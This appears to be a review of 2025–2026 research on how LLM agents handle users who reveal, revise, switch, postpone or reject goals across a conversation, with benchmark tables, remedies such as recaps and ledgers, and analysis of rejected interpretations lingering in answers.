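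- **Reveal:** the user adds a detail, such as wanting vegan food. This corresponds to an added constraint.
- **Revision:** the user changes a detail, such as New York to Brooklyn.
- **Switch:** the user moves to a related task, such as booking a table, and some of the details carry over.

The researchers build each conversation backwards from an ordinary test question with a known answer. That question becomes the user's final request, so the original test can grade the final answer automatically. An LLM then invents related tasks for the user to ask about first and details for the user to correct along the way. These earlier turns aren't graded. The benchmark also doesn't test postponed goals, because the user never returns to an unfinished task.

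Tack and colleagues tested nine models on maths problems, SQL database queries, web research and software repairs. Only the last two require long sequences of tool calls. The main test had six changes over seven turns, two of each kind. The table shows the accuracy of GPT 5.5, one of the strongest models in the study.

| Changes during the conversation | Maths | SQL | Research | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
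| None (one complete message) | 99.0% | 80% | 65% | 86% |
| Two reveals | 96.0% | 76% | 46% | 80% |
| Two revisions | 97.0% | 77% | 61% | 90% |
| Two switches | 87.5% | 65% | 62% | 82% |
| All six | 80.5% | 71% | 57% | 80% |

Tack and colleagues conclude that switches are consistently the hardest change. That holds for maths and SQL, but in research GPT 5.5's performance fell far more when the user revealed details gradually than when the user made a switch. The software results cover only 50 problems, so a difference of four percentage points is two problems.

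With all six changes, the nine models lost 16 to 23 percent of their original accuracy in maths, 4 to 30 percent in SQL and 6 to 71 percent in research. In software, DeepSeek V3.2 lost nothing, while GPT 5.1, Grok 4.20 and Mistral Large 3 fell to zero. Those three probably failed more because they ran out of tool calls than because they misunderstood the user. GPT 5.1 used up its limit of 100 calls per turn, and spent most of them searching through files instead of editing or running code. The researchers had doubled the limit for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6 because they kept reaching it.

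The length of the conversation doesn't explain the losses. GPT 5.1 scored 87.0 percent on maths after three changes over four turns. It scored 87.5 percent when the researchers added three turns that repeated earlier messages, and 82.0 percent when the extra turns contained new changes instead. In a similar check by Zhang and colleagues using several kinds of task, their model scored 0.734 in long conversations with no changes and 0.469 in equally long ones with changes.

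### Recaps and training

Tack and colleagues tried two simple remedies with GPT 5.5 on the SQL tasks, and both helped. One added a reminder to every message after the first, telling the model to list all the relevant conditions before answering. The other, an *oracle recap*, gave the model a correct statement of the current task and its details, which is what a perfect list of concurrent goals would contain. After two switches, the oracle recap raised accuracy from 65 to 75 percent, compared with 80 percent when the user gave the whole request in one message.

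A perfect list would therefore have recovered about two-thirds of the loss in this case. The rest had some cause other than not knowing what the user wanted, perhaps the outdated messages still in the transcript. A list an agent writes itself would probably recover less. When the researchers asked GPT 5.1 to state the user's current intent after each turn, it was right 96 percent of the time in conversations with two revisions but only 82 percent in those with two switches.

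Reasoning didn't help GPT 5.1, which scored 82 percent on the changing maths problems with it and 83 percent without it. Training did help the small model Qwen3-4B. After fewer than 50 training steps on conversations of this kind, its score rose from 64 to 76 percent, and its accuracy on complete requests rose from 94 to 95 percent.

### Newer models and unannounced shifts

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5. In their tool-calling tasks, the user proposes a new value for one detail of a call and then accepts or rejects the change. These are the results for accepted changes:

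| | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete request in one message | 86.5% | 95.2% |
| Request spread over several turns | 41.4% | 51.0% |
| Spread over several turns, with an accepted change | 34.6% | 51.9% |

Most of the loss came from spreading the request over several turns. The accepted change lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by another seven points but didn't lower Claude Sonnet 5's. Tack and colleagues found much smaller losses in maths and SQL when users revealed details gradually, possibly because their users did so in only two later turns.

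Chen and colleagues also checked the models' mistakes for outdated values. Among answers that were right without the change and wrong with it, 31 percent contained the value the user had replaced. An agent that removed old values from its list might avoid some of those errors, but most of the wrong answers didn't contain the old value and may have had other causes.

In all these tests, the user at least mentions the change. *Beyond Oracle Communication* (Zhang, Chao and colleagues, 2026) introduced *Drift-Bench++*, a benchmark in which the simulated user doesn't fully announce the change. The goal may shift when the user is losing patience, or when a question from the agent makes the user reconsider. The agent has to ask what changed, but each question reduces the user's patience. The researchers also reviewed 16,596 real sessions on a deployed agent platform and found examples of all four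 kinds of shift that the benchmark simulates.

The next table shows how often agents succeeded after the user changed the goal. All of them used DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The *Memory Ledger* agent was designed to keep track of the user's intent.

| Agent | Online shopping | Retail service | Airline service |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never asks questions | 45.9% | 33.3% | 28.7% |
| Asks questions | 48.8% | 56.1% | 40.8% |
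| Memory Ledger | 51.5% | 58.7% | 40.6% |

In customer service, asking questions made a large difference and the ledger added little. In online shopping, the ledger reduced the rate of failures that still matched the old goal from 8.4 to 6.8 percent. Its small effect is unsurprising when users don't mention that their goals have changed, because a ledger can record only what the agent has learned.

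### Returning to a postponed goal

Besides listing a postponed goal, an agent has to know when to resume it and what it had already settled. AgentChangeBench gives its banking agents tools for parking a task and resuming it later, but its recovery measure doesn't check whether the agents use them. *PyTOD* (2025) describes a dialogue system that explicitly suspends and resumes tasks. When a user returns to a suspended restaurant booking, the system creates a draft with the restaurant's name and location filled in. In the airline conversation, the same method would preserve "landing before noon" while the agent dealt with the bag.

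*Hierarchical Task Network planning in the Goal Lifecycle* (2026) describes an agent that keeps its goals in a stack. A new goal goes on top, the previous one becomes "deferred", and the agent returns to it when the new goal is finished. This simple rule for when to resume would work for the bag and the Denver flight. It would work less well if the customer said "move the flight once my boss has confirmed the meeting", because the agent might finish with the bag before the boss confirmed.

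An agent that waits for the right condition also needs to check whether the task is still necessary, since it may not be by then. *When "No Worries" Went Wrong* (2026) discusses robots that could hold a request until missing information arrived, but generally couldn't recognise that the request no longer served a purpose. It recommends recording, for each task, which events should complete it, cancel it, make it expire or prompt a question. For the Denver flight, the record could state that the goal expires when the flight departs.

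Agents also find it hard to act at the right time. *PM-Bench* (2026) tests whether agents can carry out postponed intentions over a simulated week while continuing another activity, and concludes that the main difficulty is judging when to act rather than simply forgetting. *Prospective Memory for Proactive LLM Agents* (2026) describes a method that separates storing intentions from deciding when to carry them out. Agents that used it did better than agents with other kinds of memory, and it also limited unnecessary interruptions.

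### Errors that a list could prevent

An explicit list should help most when the user has announced a change and the agent has lost track of it. The table applies this to the errors described above and to one other. Zhang and colleagues observed in *When Users Change Their Minds* that agents often put a new value in the wrong part of a tool call.

| Error | Would a correct list help? |
|---|---|
| Continuing with the old goal after an announced shift | Yes, if the agent updates and checks the list before acting |
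| Using a replaced value | Often, although the old value remains in the transcript |
| Forgetting a postponed goal | Yes, if the entry specifies when to resume |
| Putting a new value in the wrong part of a tool call | Only if the entry specifies what the value applies to |
| Leaving an old value in a web form | Only if the agent checks the form against the list |
| Looking up the same order again | No, the agent needs a record of tool results |
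| Missing a change that the user never mentioned | No, the agent has to ask |
| Using up all the tool calls while searching files | No, the agent needs to budget its calls |

The wording of an entry can affect whether the agent changes the wrong part of a tool call. If the airline customer says "make it two bags", the entry "two bags" could apply to either booking, while "two bags on the Boston booking" applies to only one.

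Reading the list back to the user before an important action could catch both unannounced changes and mistakes in the list. Zhang and colleagues have some evidence that a restatement at that point helps, from an agent that handled deliveries and travel bookings. The agent scored 0.697 when the user gave the final request directly, 0.594 when the request changed along the way, and 0.720 when it changed but the user restated the final version at the end. It completed 19 percent of tasks perfectly in all three cases, so the restatement raised the score by improving partly correct results.

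## When a rejected interpretation stays active

An agent can remove a goal from its list and still be influenced by it. Suppose a user asks for help polishing a memo for "tomorrow's review". The agent assumes this is a board meeting and writes something brief and upbeat. The user then explains that it is an engineering postmortem, a meeting about why a rollout failed. The agent adds the root causes, but the memo still plays down the failure and is vague about the technical details.

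Jianzhe Lin and colleagues at Meta use this example in *Clarification Is Not Correction*, published in September 2026. The correction is short, recent and explicit, so the model probably didn't forget it. The researchers think the model settled on one reading too early and then treated the correction as an addition to that reading.

### The earlier result: tasks revealed in pieces

The premature answers that Laban and colleagues observed in May 2025 were an earlier sign of this problem. One of their maths problems asks how long Jay needs to build up 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and two melt every 15 minutes. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long until Jay is ready, then gives the facts one message at a time. A model that answers before the user mentions the melting will give three hours, and later has to change that to five.

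The study covered 600 tasks of six kinds, including code, database queries and summaries, and ran each one ten times per model and setting. On average, the models lost 39 percent of their single-message performance when the information arrived in pieces over several messages. Rewording doesn't explain the loss, because the models kept 95 percent of that performance when all the pieces came in one message. Two models translated documents about as well when the text arrived in pieces as when it arrived all at once, probably because new sentences rarely required them to revise earlier ones.

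The researchers used the repeated runs to measure ability separately from reliability. They defined *aptitude* as a model's 90th percentile score on a task, and *unreliability* as the gap between its 90th and 10th percentile scores. Aptitude fell by 16 percent, while unreliability rose by 112 percent, to a gap of about 50 points. The models could usually still do the tasks, but their success varied greatly from run to run. That would make sense if success depended on whether an early guess was right. Setting the temperature to 0 for both the model and the simulated user still left a gap of about 30 points.

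Laban and colleagues also tested whether repeating the information helped. These are the average scores on four kinds of task:

| How the user gave the information | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces in one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per message, then a full recap | 66.5 | 76.6 |
| Each message repeats all earlier pieces | 61.8 | 65.3 |

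After a full recap, the latest message to the model contains everything in the single-message version. The model still scores 14 to 18 points lower, and the main difference is the earlier conversation.

### How a clarification should change the belief

Lin and colleagues describe the problem using Bayes' rule. After the first message about the memo, the model should treat both a board meeting and a postmortem as plausible. A user who meant a postmortem is far more likely to send the clarification, so the model should then assign nearly all the probability to that reading. In *early posterior collapse*, the model behaves as if the board meeting had a probability of 1 from the start, and under Bayes' rule no later message can lower that probability.

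The researchers can't observe these probabilities, so they look for traces of the rejected reading in the final answer, which they call *old-hypothesis contamination*. The traces can be in the wording, meaning or structure, such as a function that still takes the inputs from the rejected reading. They show that the old reading affected the answer, but not how. A model could leave the same traces by copying phrases from its earlier draft, without keeping any estimate of what the user wants.

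They tested Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash on 290 generated tasks in writing, planning and coding, plus 50 that they wrote by hand. Gemini 2.5 Pro also judged the answers, so it graded its own work. In one experiment, the models received equivalent information in different orders:

| Order | Gemini 2.5 Pro: success | Gemini 2.5 Flash: success |
|---|---|---|
| Full request | 54.2% | 62.3% |
| Clarification first | 50.0% | 55.4% |
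| Ambiguous request first | 42.8% | 45.7% |

Both models did worst when the ambiguous request came first. A simple preference for the latest message should have helped in that case, because the clarification came last. But contamination didn't rise consistently with the change in order, and Lin and colleagues don't rule out that the models were generally sensitive to how information is arranged.

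Coding had the highest average contamination score, at 0.256, compared with 0.141 for planning and 0.125 for writing. An early assumption in a program can affect its data formats, interfaces and control flow, so changing one line is rarely enough. Models acknowledged the correction in 93.5 percent of coding trials but revised their behaviour in only 86.4 percent, so in at least 7 percent they acknowledged the correction without acting on it.

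These scores suggest that severe contamination was rare. With an ordinary transcript, the average score was 0.177, and only 1.2 percent of answers scored 2 or more. If the judge gave only whole-number scores, at most 18 percent of answers showed any contamination, but 57 percent failed, so most failures must have had some other cause.

### Summaries that settle an open question

An agent with a long transcript often replaces it with a summary, which can turn a guess into an apparent fact. This invented conversation extends the memo example:

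| The user's message | Summary that keeps the doubt | Summary that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| "Polish this memo for tomorrow's review." | memo for a board meeting or a postmortem | memo for a board meeting |
| "Keep it to one page." | one page; kind of review still unknown | one-page memo for a board meeting |
| "Put the failed rollout first." | one page; rollout first; probably a postmortem | one-page board memo that opens with the rollout |

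Suppose the third message is four times as likely if the review is a postmortem. The message then raises the probability of a postmortem to 0.80 if the two readings start equally likely, but only to 0.17 if the summary has left that probability at 0.05. The user has never mentioned a board and may not discover the assumption until they read the memo.

Lin and colleagues found that 62.5 percent of summaries of ambiguous conversations resolved the ambiguity, while the rest preserved it. Only 5 percent of the summaries contained the wrong interpretation, so resolving the ambiguity often did no immediate harm. The next table shows how summaries and other methods affected the final answers.

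| What the model used | Success | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transcript | 43.2% | 0.177 |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 44.3% | 0.182 |
| Summary | 48.7% | 0.228 |
| Record of a single current reading | 44.6% | 0.295 |
| List of several readings | not in this comparison | 1.029 |

Summaries raised both success and contamination, so they evidently preserved useful information while losing track of what was uncertain.

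The result for lists is more worrying for anyone building an agent that tracks candidate goals. Some of the contamination may come from the format, since an answer that discusses several readings will mention the rejected one. But in a separate test, longer lists didn't reliably improve success. Going from one reading to five raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's success rate from 4.7 to 19.1 percent and lowered Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 22.6 to 5.0 percent. Like the unfiltered lists in 20 Questions, the prompts had no reliable way to remove contradicted readings.

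### Four operations and two small tests

Lin and colleagues argue that a tracking system needs to do at least four things:

1. Represent the plausible readings.
2. Track the questions that are still open.
3. Update the readings as evidence arrives.
4. Invalidate the readings that the evidence contradicts.

If an open question would change the answer substantially, the agent should ask it before starting work. When a clarification $c$ arrives, the agent updates its set of readings $H_t$ as follows:

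$$H_{t+1} = \{z \in H_t : z \text{ is consistent with } c\} \cup H_{\text{new}}(c)$$

The first part removes contradicted readings, and the second adds any new ones that the clarification suggests. The agent then writes a new answer instead of editing the old one. Like CUP, this method removes contradicted readings completely, so it has the same risk of losing the right one.

The researchers tested parts of this procedure with prompts but didn't build the whole system. In one test, they told the model to discard its earlier assumptions after the clarification and start again. Success rose from 17.5 to 27.5 percent, and contamination fell from 0.100 to zero. The percentages fit 40 trials per condition, which would mean success rose from 7 trials to 11. That difference could easily be due to chance.

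The second test compared four ways of responding to an ambiguous request:

| Policy | Committed to a wrong reading | Average contamination |
|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | 40.0% | 1.20 |
| List assumptions, then answer | 27.3% | 0.82 |
| Ask first | 0% | 0.40 |
| Resolve the ambiguity, then write a fresh answer | 0% | 0.00 |

An agent that asks before answering is unlikely to commit to a wrong reading, so the zeros in the middle column are unsurprising. The last column is more informative because it suggests that asking alone doesn't remove all traces of the wrong reading. But these percentages appear to come from only about ten trials per policy. Lin and colleagues present both tests as checks on their explanation, not as general solutions.

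### What newer models do

Newer models still perform worse when a task arrives in pieces. In *What If LLMs Ate Their Words*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) repeated Laban and colleagues' experiment on five models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the older GPT-4o lost 19.3.

Chen and colleagues directly tested the effect of rejected changes. In one of their problems, a chef buys four bags of onions. The user suggests changing this to two bags, then says to ignore the revision, so the correct cost is still $300 rather than $150. For comparison, another version replaces the suggestion and rejection with two neutral questions about the number of bags. The table shows accuracy pooled over 414 tasks in maths, code, databases and tool calling.

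| What happened partway through | Average of eight models | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No interruption | 55.4% | 63.0% | 61.1% |
| Two neutral questions | 51.0% | 60.9% | 54.1% |
| A change proposed and rejected | 47.4% | 53.9% | 58.2% |

On average, a rejected change lowered scores by eight points, but neutral questions alone lowered them by more than four. GPT-5.6 Luna was particularly sensitive to the rejected change. Claude Sonnet 5's score fell more from the neutral questions, so a failure to discard rejected content can't fully explain its losses.

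The models' mistakes provide more direct evidence. Across ten models, when a question was answered correctly without the interruption but incorrectly after the rejection, the wrong answer contained the rejected value 60 percent of the time. In four models, accuracy fell by 21 points after four rejections, compared with 8 points after four rounds of neutral questions.

A rejected interpretation can influence an answer through the user's words even if the model never acted on it. When Chen and colleagues put the task, the proposed change and its rejection into one message, the model had no earlier draft to copy, but average accuracy still fell from 91.7 to 84.2 percent.

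An agent's own earlier replies can also keep an old interpretation active. Li and colleagues took finished conversations, replaced every earlier reply from the model with "Acknowledged", and had the model regenerate its last reply. This corrected 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some answers would have changed on a second attempt anyway, but in a small control with 40 conversations, Qwen3-14B gained 36 points more from the replacement than from simply answering again.

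Coding agents did better when they saw the whole history before starting work. In *SpecPath*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave 14 combinations of models and agent software the same five programming tasks with different histories. The agents succeeded 78.8 percent of the time with a direct specification, 81.1 percent when the specification replaced an earlier requirement and 80.3 percent when it cancelled one. In 35 of 100 cases where an agent succeeded with the direct specification, it failed with at least one of four equivalent histories. But an agent that randomly failed one run in ten would also fail at least one of four runs 34 percent of the time. Merely repeating a requirement caused more of these failures than replacing or cancelling one did.

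Training can reduce the losses. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) trained models to respond to a conversation the way copies of themselves responded to the complete request in one message. Models with 3 to 14 billion parameters reached 92 to 100 percent of their single-message performance. Chen and colleagues used a similar method with the user's final decision included in the complete request. Accuracy after rejected changes rose from 31.5 to 38.6 percent across four models, but Qwen3-8B got worse at maths problems with rejected changes.

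### Removing an entry and removing its influence

Deleting a candidate goal doesn't delete the user's sentences that suggested it, the agent's replies that assumed it or the actions already taken to achieve it. A designer can respond to a rejection in at least three ways:

| Response | Strength | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Delete silently | cheap, and doesn't repeat the rejected goal | the transcript still contains it, and the agent may propose it again |
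| Mark as rejected | keeps a record that can block the same proposal | the model reads the rejected goal again |
| Restart from a clean summary | removes the old sentences as well as the entry | takes extra work and may lose details or settle open questions |

Silent deletion works if the next step uses only the goal list. It is less effective if the planner also reads the transcript, as GOOD's does. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (Huang, Choshen and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks for clustering code that uses the UMAP method, then asks for t-SNE instead. The model changed the method but kept a distance setting from its UMAP code, which caused a bug. When the researchers removed the earlier reply, the model wrote correct code. A goal list containing only "use t-SNE" would have been accurate in both cases.

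Marking an entry as rejected helps when an LLM would otherwise keep proposing it, as with the household robots. But the label puts the rejected words back into the prompt, and Chen and colleagues' single-message results suggest that their presence alone can cause mistakes. An explicit rejection may also be too weak. In tests with video models, *The Cost of Conversation* (2026) found that telling LLaVA-Video-7B its earlier answer was wrong raised accuracy by 1 point, while blocking access to its earlier replies raised it by 22 points. The two approaches gave similar results on three other models.

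Wu and colleagues propose keeping a ledger that labels each requirement as active, superseded or cancelled, and basing the agent's plan only on the active ones. This would let the step that proposes goals check the rejected entries without showing them to the model that writes the answer. Wu and colleagues haven't tested the ledger, and recommend comparing it with a summary of the same length.

Restarting the conversation removes more of the rejected interpretation's influence. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to ask the model to consolidate everything they have said, then take the result to a new chat. *ERGO* (2025) automates a similar process. When the model's uncertainty about its next words exceeds a threshold, the system rewrites the prompt and passes it to a fresh copy of the model. Clearing only the goal list, as the revised GOOD agent does at its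 context limit, wouldn't have the same effect.

How well a restart works depends on the summary. GPT-4o's single-message score of 90.9 came from a complete list of the original pieces, but a model's summary may omit some or treat an open question as settled. Keeping the user's messages word for word and summarising only the agent's replies can reduce this risk. In real chats, Huang and colleagues found that one-sentence summaries of the replies often matched or beat the full transcript while using about an eighth of the context. Those tests compared the general quality of answers and didn't focus on rejected readings.

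Some old replies are worth keeping because users refer back to them, as in "the second reference doesn't work." Li and colleagues found that blanking out replies raised scores by 22 points on tool-calling tasks but lowered them by 13 on coding tasks. When they replaced one reply at a time in conversations that had gone wrong, the change helped for 32 percent of replies, did harm for 11 percent and made no difference for the rest. A reply's position in the conversation was a poor guide to its effect, so an agent couldn't choose well by simply deleting the oldest or newest replies.

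None of the three responses undoes the agent's earlier actions, and it can be hard to decide which actions to undo. If the agent has put butter and eggs in the cart for a classic sponge and the user then says "no dairy", the agent has to remove the butter, but the user may still need the eggs for the boxed mix. To decide what to undo, the agent needs a log that links each action to every goal it served. It can then reverse the actions that no remaining goal supports, and tell the user about any that it can't reverse.
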